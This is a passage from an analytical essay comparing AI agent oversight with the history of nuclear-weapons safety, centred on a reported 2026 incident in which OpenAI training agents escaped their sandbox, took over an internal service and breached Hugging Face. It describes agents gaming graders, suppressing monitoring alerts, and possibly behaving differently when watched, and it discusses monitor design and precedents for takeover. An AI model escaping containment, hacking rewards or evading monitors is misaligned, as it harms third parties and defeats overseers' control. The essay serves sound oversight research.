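OpenAI's staff and managers are a separate layer from the agents. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone at the company wanted the attack, or that the agents were acting in its commercial interest. But people decided how to train the agents, whether to watch them and when to stop the test. The technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people learned or did |
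|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
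| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about its own systems led OpenAI to the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement |

The staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using a message board, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not realize that this was significant. This looks more like poor communication than concealment. Stopping a run delays research, so the staff had some reason to want it to continue, but there is no evidence that this influenced their advice.

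OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not use them on these tests. It later found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That version benefited from hindsight, but even the older one might have detected hundreds of agents discussing a break-in.

OpenAI has since required such monitoring for tests of its more capable models. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also plans to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security would not be enough by itself.

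### The warning shot and the outside investigation

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used the same phrase on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and added that it "might be the last one we get". The phrase is fair for the rest of the world, which had not seen anything like this before, but too generous to OpenAI, which had been getting warnings since late May. It also shifts attention from the decision to keep one company's test running to a danger that all AI companies share.

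OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outside investigators in before its own investigation had finished. It invited them back twice when they needed more data and paid for about $400,000 worth of computing, though it paid them no fee. But it chose the dates they could study and could remove any information that was not public. The investigators say that, apart from the gaps they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

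The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. Richard Shay, the civilian who forced the Navy to fix its missiles, had a vote in the group that reviewed them, whereas METR needed an invitation to investigate and will need others for future investigations.

### California's lawsuit

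California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. Bonta wants a court to order changes and take away any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

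California and OpenAI disagree about whether the company should have foreseen the attack. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". OpenAI's own timeline supports the state's claim, because agents in other training runs had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. But OpenAI may not have known about those episodes until it investigated the July attack, although it could have found them earlier by looking.

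According to Xinhua, the complaint also says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Sagan's theory predicts this kind of gap when reports can hurt the people who make them. The gap is still an allegation, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial.

OpenAI may not have had to disclose the Hugging Face attack, since California's law on advanced AI did not require it to, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Bonta's complaint uses the company's publications against it, including an October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies could conclude that publishing less is safer. If a law required them to report such incidents, withholding that information would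 also be risky.

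## Whether organizational interests are a good model of learned AI goals

Sagan's theory applies to OpenAI's managers and security staff without adjustment, because an AI company has units, schedules and a reputation to protect, just as SAC did. Applying it to the AI agents requires an analogy between an officer's interests and a model's learned goals.

In Perrow's account, accidents need only parts that fail and combine in unexpected ways. Sagan and Feaver added parts that have their own aims and may therefore hide information or look for a way around a safeguard. If training can give a model such aims, nuclear safety studies are a close precedent in that they explain how self-interested parts behave inside a complex and dangerous system that somebody else is supposed to control. This does not imply that AI accidents will be as rare as nuclear ones. These studies would not be the closest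 precedent if another field explained the same behavior better, or if models had nothing that works like an interest.

### How AI writers have used accident theory

AI researchers have borrowed from Perrow and the high reliability school for years, mostly to think about the people who build and use AI. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that people and AI together must form a high reliability organization wherever mistakes could be catastrophic. His example was face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but also got 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thought the technology should not be used in body cameras, because a police officer facing an armed suspect cannot check every alarm as a careful team at a public event can.

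Dietterich also wanted AI systems to watch the human team for overconfidence and hubris, and to have the power to halt operations, like the sailor on the carrier's flight deck. He did not discuss whether an AI system might have a reason to withhold a warning.

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) combined both accident theories with ideas from AI safety. Of 92 incidents in a public database, they found only two in which the AI could pass for a malicious agent. In one, a video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players, and in the other, bots on Wikipedia made competing edits. They also wrote that a designer wants a useful agent while the agent's goal is to maximize its reward, so the two are "always misaligned". But they made this point in a passage on robustness, apart from their discussion of accidents in organizations.

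*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, drew on the same tradition to argue for a strong safety culture in AI companies. It warned that human factors can make a lock almost useless, as they did with the eight dials on the Minuteman panel.

Work from 2026 cites Sagan but still treats the AI mainly as a hazardous technology that people operate. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that competition leads AI companies to see safety work as friction. They compare the companies' self-written safety policies to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the government's safety analysis. They cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that dangerous behavior by models is no longer hypothetical. In their theory, though, the model corresponds to the reactor,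 not to one of its operators. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also treats agents as components, judging them by standards from fields such as flight software and reactor protection, where inconsistent behavior is a liability.

Other writers do treat AI agents as parties with interests, but they tend to take their theory from economics, as in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts accidents and misalignment in separate categories. In an accident, people or machines cause harm without realizing it, while in misalignment the AI knowingly acts against its developers' intent. Sagan's cases are harder to separate this way. For example, the men at Malmstrom knowingly broke a safety rule, but if one of their missiles had gone off, it would still have been an accident.

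Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, comes closer to connecting the subjects. Navaie borrows standards of evidence from aviation and nuclear power, but notes that models may mask unsafe behavior during tests, a problem that high-reliability engineering "largely does not face". That is a fair description of the engineering, but one of Sagan's main subjects is how people in organizations hide things from superiors and inspectors, and AI writers have made little use of that part of his work.

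### Officers and AI systems compared

| Point | Officers | AI systems | Does the nuclear finding carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of aims | Position and career | Training | Yes, changed |
| Distance from ordinary human aims | Small | Unknown | The warnings do, the reassurance does not |
| Penalties, careers and loyalty | Strong influence | Influence mostly through training | Yes, changed |
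| Readable motives | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, changed |
| Shared faults | Some | Nearly all, between copies | Yes, with more force |
| Ability | Close to their overseers' | Already greater at some tasks | Less as the gap grows |
| Outside correction | Slow but possible | Possible so far | Yes, while people can stop the system |

### Where aims come from and how far they can stray

Sagan could predict a good deal about an officer from his position, without knowing his character. Similarly, a good deal about a model can be predicted from its training. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares companies with groups of AI agents. It argues that incentives in a company depend on factors such as contracts and the balance of risk and reward, while incentives in a group of agents depend on the reward function,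 the rule that scores what the agents do. So a developer who rewards test scores should expect a model that pursues test scores, just as the Air Force should have expected its officers at Malmstrom to pursue them.

An officer responds to the incentives he faces now, while a trained model carries the effects of old incentives into new situations. When SAC wanted to save money on crews, it soon dropped its resistance to a working launch lock. The July agents, however, had learned to satisfy graders, and they tried to satisfy a requirement that their grader did not have.

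The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways in which a model can learn the wrong goal. In one, the developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. For example, when researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, the systems got better at convincing people their answers were correct, but not at answering correctly. In the other, the model draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

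Sagan's theory easily explains the feedback experiment but not the coin example, because his officers want things their positions actually reward. Merton's account is more helpful for the coin example. The official who refused Bernt Balchen citizenship had learned to value a residence rule that usually served its purpose, and he followed it in a case where it didn't.

Barkett and colleagues rely on an idea that may describe the process even better, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance." She used the term for what happened at NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen rubber seals erode on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Nobody had to weigh a private benefit against the risk of getting caught. Reinforcement learning can work the same way, since each rewarded shortcut makes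 the next one more likely, whether or not the model calculates the benefit.

A serious objection to the whole analogy is that shared human needs keep officers' interests within narrow limits. A colonel who wants a promotion also wants his children to live, and this probably did as much as any lock to prevent an unauthorized launch. Xian and colleagues point out that language models have had no genuine human experience and did not go through the evolution that shaped human social behavior. But the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers train them to be helpful, so their aims may stay close to human ones by imitation. Nobody knows how well imitation would hold up in situations the training did not cover.

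The objection does weaken the reassuring part of the nuclear record, because decades without an unauthorized launch are evidence about people with families and provide very little evidence about machines. It does not weaken the evidence from bypassed safeguards. The officers who bypassed the Minuteman's safeguards had ordinary aims, so a model would not need strange ones to do something similar.

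The nuclear cases are good evidence that mild conflicts of interest lead to bypassed safeguards, but they are not evidence for or against an AI takeover. SAC's leaders had different aims from McNamara on launch locks, but they did not want to overthrow him. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the argument that misaligned AI would take power from humanity, and finds that the argument requires misalignment in a much stronger sense than usual. The AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so strongly that it outweighed everything else, not just have some unintended goals.

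### Penalties, careers and loyalty

Feaver's officers weigh what they gain from a bypass against the risk of a penalty. Williams and Yampolskiy thought that punishing an AI would be meaningless because it is not a person. Training can still have some of the effect of punishment. When developers catch misconduct and give it a low score, the model becomes less likely to repeat it, even if it feels no fear.

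A simple example gives an idea of how much monitoring this takes. Suppose a model that works honestly solves a task with probability *q* and scores 1. If it cheats, it scores 1 unless a monitor catches it, which happens with probability *p*, and then it loses *s* points. Training favors cheating when

(1 − *p*) − *p* × *s* > *q*

If *s* is 5 and the model can solve a task 90 percent of the time, the monitor has to catch only about 2 percent of the cheating to make honesty the model's better option. If the task is impossible, the monitor has to catch about 17 percent, ten times as much. Developers therefore need the closest monitoring on the hardest tasks, where fake solutions may also be hardest to recognize.

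Penalties can backfire with models much as they do with missile crews. Officers who fear punishment stop reporting problems, and a model penalized only for the cheating that developers detect may learn to hide it. Developers have the advantage that they can retrain a model, but only after they find the problem.

A model also has no promotion to lose, which makes honest reporting easier to arrange. American pilots would not report their mistakes until they could report them to an agency that had no power to punish them. An AI developer could give an agent some credit for reporting a broken task and stopping. If the credit is too generous, agents might report solvable tasks as broken, much as the programmer at Ignalina apparently planted the virus he reported.

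If a model values something it could lose, ordinary deterrence might work on it. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, note that economic models normally assume the agent works for a wage, and suggest that computing power could replace the wage for an AI. Loyalty is harder to apply to AI. Malmstrom's officers kept quiet about friends they served with, and the July agents had no such history, though their training to collaborate may have had a similar effect.

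### Hidden motives and identical colleagues

AI developers can read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, whereas historians usually have to guess why an officer did something. Developers can also run the model through the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, which no inspector could do with a missile crew.

However, the written reasoning is not fully trustworthy. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), insists that companies must be able to read it, but adds that nobody yet knows how to make it consistently faithful to what the model is doing. Rauba and colleagues add that an AI agent supervising others does not automatically see what they have read and cannot easily work out what the numbers inside them compute. A model could also behave well only because it recognizes a test, and Navaie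 warns that passing may then be a sign of deception. Nuclear organizations had a milder but familiar version of this problem, as Malmstrom's good inspection results showed.

One of the oldest nuclear safeguards is that a missile officer who wants to launch without orders has to recruit others, any of whom might report him. Copies of a model weaken this safeguard, because if one copy is willing to break a rule, the next probably is too, without having to be persuaded.

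*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) tries to make AI more dependable by giving several agents the same step and accepting the answer they agree on, which it presents as high reliability theory in practice. Agreement filters out random mistakes well, but not an aim that all the agents share, just as duplicate telephone lines did not help SAC when they ran through one point. Nadella's answer is to use different models, so that none has to verify its own work. This is sensible, but models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text by similar methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same problem about AI safety methods. Developers increasingly use several of these methods as layers of defense, which works well only if the layers do not all fail under the same conditions.

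### Ability and outside correction

SAC knew more about its missiles than the civilians did, but it was not more intelligent than they were. Anyone McNamara sent to look at the Minuteman panel would have understood it after an hour's explanation. With help from Sandia's metallurgists, Richard Shay forced the Navy to change its missiles. The overseers of an AI system could also hire experts, but experts are less useful if the system is better at the subject than they are. Barkett and colleagues add that the knowledge needed to evaluate the most advanced models accumulates inside the companies that build them, so outside reviewers fall further behind every year.

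Ability also affects how well overseers can anticipate dangerous actions. A missile crew could do only a few dangerous things, and SAC's inspectors knew what most of them were. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. It invents a catalyst that does so quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Overseers could easily write a rule against this, but only if they had already thought of the danger.

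Developers have more power over a model than any defense secretary had over SAC, in that they can shut it down or retrain it and it has no supporters in Congress. OpenAI deactivated its main research model after the July break-in without any sign of resistance. As long as developers keep this power, Sagan's advice about strong outside authority applies to AI almost unchanged, though that authority must also cover the company, which does have supporters. The nuclear record offers almost no guidance about an agent that could prevent its own removal, since even General MacArthur went home when President Truman dismissed him.

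### What economists know about agents

Economists have studied self-interested agents for longer and with more mathematics, so their work is the most obvious alternative to Sagan's. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, responded to a scenario in which AI systems gradually gain influence until people lose control. Hanson thought this scenario did not fit the large literature on agency failures. Agents in economic models collect some "agency rents", which are extra gains they keep because nobody monitors them perfectly, but they rarely ruin their employers. He put the burden of proof on anyone who thought AI would be radically different.

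Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals that can restrain AI systems.

Carlier and Davidson then searched the literature and consulted economists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. That assumption rules out catastrophic surprises, so the modest losses in these models are weak evidence that AI is safe. Armstrong's argument is stronger than Hanson's, although Carlier and Davidson think new models could still help estimate how much AI agents would gain at their users' expense.

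Economists are good at separating the effects of information from those of motive. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that if a principal and an agent know the same things, the principal can in theory write a contract that makes the agent behave well even if their goals differ. If the agent knows more, things can go wrong even when both want the same result. Sagan's readers could easily blame a conflict of interest for a failure that better information would have prevented.

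*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the reward function to an incomplete contract. Contracts have gaps because lawyers cannot foresee every situation and some of what people value is too hard to measure or enforce. Developers have the same trouble with rewards. Courts, customs and common sense fill the gaps in contracts. General Power's order to make the Minutemen launchable was also incomplete, and Colonel Andrus relied on SAC's belief that a good officer finds a way to fill the gap. An AI agent has to fill such gaps with whatever it picked up in training, and the paper recommends that researchers teach AI systems to use human norms for this.

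A result from contract theory explains the Malmstrom exams better than anything in Sagan. When an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest. The principal can do better by weakening those rewards, as the Air Force eventually did when it made the exams pass/fail.

Economists' standard remedy, paying for results, applies less well to AI agents. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works. The miner shirks on a fixed wage but works hard if he gets $100 whenever he finds a lot of gold, which raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner cannot fake gold. An AI agent that can produce convincing fake solutions will respond to the same kind of bonus by producing more of them.

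Contract theory also explains little about accidents. It can explain why a crew hides a fault, but not how that fault later combines with two others that nobody knew about.

### Insiders, bodyguards and conquerors

Sagan and Matthew Bunn disagreed in 2004 about adding guards, and later wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* together (Bunn and Sagan 2014). They describe a case in which someone set off explosives on the steel pressure vessel of a nuclear reactor, apparently to send a message to management. They also write that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

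Nadella wants companies to treat AI models as insider risks of this kind, "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable insider can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He recommends these measures, among others:

- The controls on what a model can access and do should be outside the model.
- Every meaningful action should leave a record that nobody can tamper with.
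- An authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.
- Companies should tell the people affected when a system fails, and share what they learned.

Nadella says he is setting the problem of alignment aside, and mistakes and outside control are different from a learned goal. But his controls do not depend on why a model misbehaves, which is their main strength. A tamper-proof record would have been useful at Malmstrom in 1962 whether the officers were ambitious or afraid. Microsoft has a commercial interest in selling businesses software to control other companies' models, but that does not make the advice wrong.

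This approach gives more practical guidance than Sagan's theory but explains less. A company could follow it and limit an insider's access without learning how its own promotions and inspections might have created the problem. Insider programs also try to pick out a few disloyal people from a mostly loyal staff, but testing one copy of a model amounts to screening every copy. This saves work if the test is good, but a bad test could clear every copy of a dangerous model.

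Carlier and Davidson mention another precedent, suggested by Hanson, in which guards assassinated the national leaders they were supposed to protect. A bodyguard has to be armed and close to the person he protects, which makes him both useful and dangerous. Unlike the nuclear cases, these involve an agent who successfully turns on his principal. But engineers can learn little from them about how faults spread through a complicated system.

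Some writers on AI risk look to conquest instead. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred Spaniards, at a time when civil war and disease had weakened the empire. The Spaniards had much better weapons, and the Incas had no higher authority to appeal to. The nuclear comparison is weakest in this kind of situation. But the Incas had not trained Pizarro and had no chance to test him first. The British East India Company is a closer fit, because it started as a trading firm with a royal charter and ended up governing much of India. Parliament took over in 1858, but only after a major rebellion.

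Evolution is a better model than organizational interests for how learned goals arise. It favored ancestors who liked sweet food when sugar was scarce, and their descendants still like it even when it makes them ill. Rewarding one thing can therefore produce a different goal, as with the agent and its coin. Unlike AI training, however, evolution had no developer who could look at the results and change the rewards.

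For AI agents that people can still supervise, Sagan's work is the closest of these precedents because it covers both why someone would hide a fault and the damage the hidden fault can do in a complex system. It needs to be supplemented with economics on how to set rewards and with security expertise on how to limit access. If AI systems ever become able to resist correction, the precedents involving bodyguards and conquerors will be more relevant than those involving missile crews.

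### Whether models have interests at all

Calling a learned tendency an "interest" may credit models with more purpose than they have. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking how consistent AI mistakes are. They had models answer the same questions at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, as one would expect of a model pursuing the wrong goal. Variance is the random part of a model's error. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In exam questions, programming tasks and safety tests, this share rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were often no more consistent than smaller models, or less so. The researchers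 expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehavior more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

If they are right, Perrow is a better guide to AI than Sagan. But they measure incoherence as the proportion of error that comes from variance, and that proportion can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose one model's error is 0.50, half of it from variance, and a better model's error is 0.10, with 80 percent from variance. The better model counts as more incoherent, although its bias² is 0.02 rather than 0.25 and its variance is 0.08 rather than 0.25.

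The measure is also based on results, so it can miss an aim that agents pursue in many different ways. The July agents were often disorganized, yet nearly all of those in the investigators' sample were targeting the grader. Consistent results can also suggest an aim where there is none, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time out of ignorance. The study used models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, and models have improved a great deal since then.

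Hägele and colleagues do not conclude that learned goals are harmless. They think their results make it more important to study models that cheat to get high scores because developers rewarded the wrong thing. The July agents seem to have had this kind of goal. The evidence from Hägele and colleagues counts mostly against the idea of an AI that schemes patiently to carry out a single long-term plan, and Sagan's officers did not behave that way either.

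Experts disagree about applying the word "goal" to AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who attributes harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another acknowledges that an AI's goals may not form as a person's do, but still chooses to call its unintended actions "pursuing a goal".

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by defining conflicts of interest in terms of behavior. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of personal AI agents that recommend purchases, uses the term "adversarial delegation" when an agent recommends more expensive options to people it takes to be rich, even if they have asked it not to. The definition compares average prices and makes no assumption about intentions. Biologists reason similarly about cancer cells, which evade the body's defenses without intending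 anything.

The word "interest" is useful if it helps predict what a model does after developers fix a problem. If they block one way of cheating and the model goes back to honest work, the cheating was probably a simple error or a bad habit. If the model keeps finding new ways to get the same reward, they should plan for it as they would for a self-interested officer, whatever is going on inside it.

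### Whether ordinary safety methods are enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that people can control with mostly familiar methods. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take a similar position from the perspective of safety science. They deny that AI is so new or alien that safety has to start from scratch. They also reject talk of risk "from AI" because they think it distracts from the companies, incentives and procedures around the technology. They want senior positions for safety staff, rewards for "curmudgeons" who look for problems, and honest reviews after near-misses.

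One example is a program that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used the cost of past treatment to estimate how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this. The harm can be explained without supposing that the program wanted anything, and a better choice of measure would have prevented it.

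OpenAI's lapses in monitoring and communication in July were just as ordinary, and a company that followed the advice of Kroll and colleagues would probably have stopped the agents earlier.

Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to generally assume that the people running a system acted in good faith and tried to avoid failure. That is a good rule for Three Mile Island, where blaming the operators would have hidden the bad design, but it would have misled anyone investigating Malmstrom in 1962. Kroll and colleagues do list bad incentives and the concealment of risk among the causes of disasters, so safety science can clearly account for self-interested people. The remaining question is whether it also needs to account for self-interested components.

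An ordinary component, such as a valve, does not fail more often because it has a backup, or less often because an inspector is in the room. Engineers can therefore test it a thousand times and trust the result. A trained model might behave differently when it detects a monitor, in which case good test results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves unmonitored.

Defenders of ordinary methods can answer that computer security has dealt with clever opponents for decades. Nadella makes this point himself, and traces the idea of putting controls outside the program to the 1970s. Most of the tools do already exist, but security engineers start by assuming that somebody will try to get around the controls, and AI companies have to decide whether to assume this about their own models. They could look for evidence by giving a model the same tasks with and without signs that anyone is watching.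 If the signs make no difference across many tasks and several generations of models, engineers will have a much better case for treating a model like a valve.
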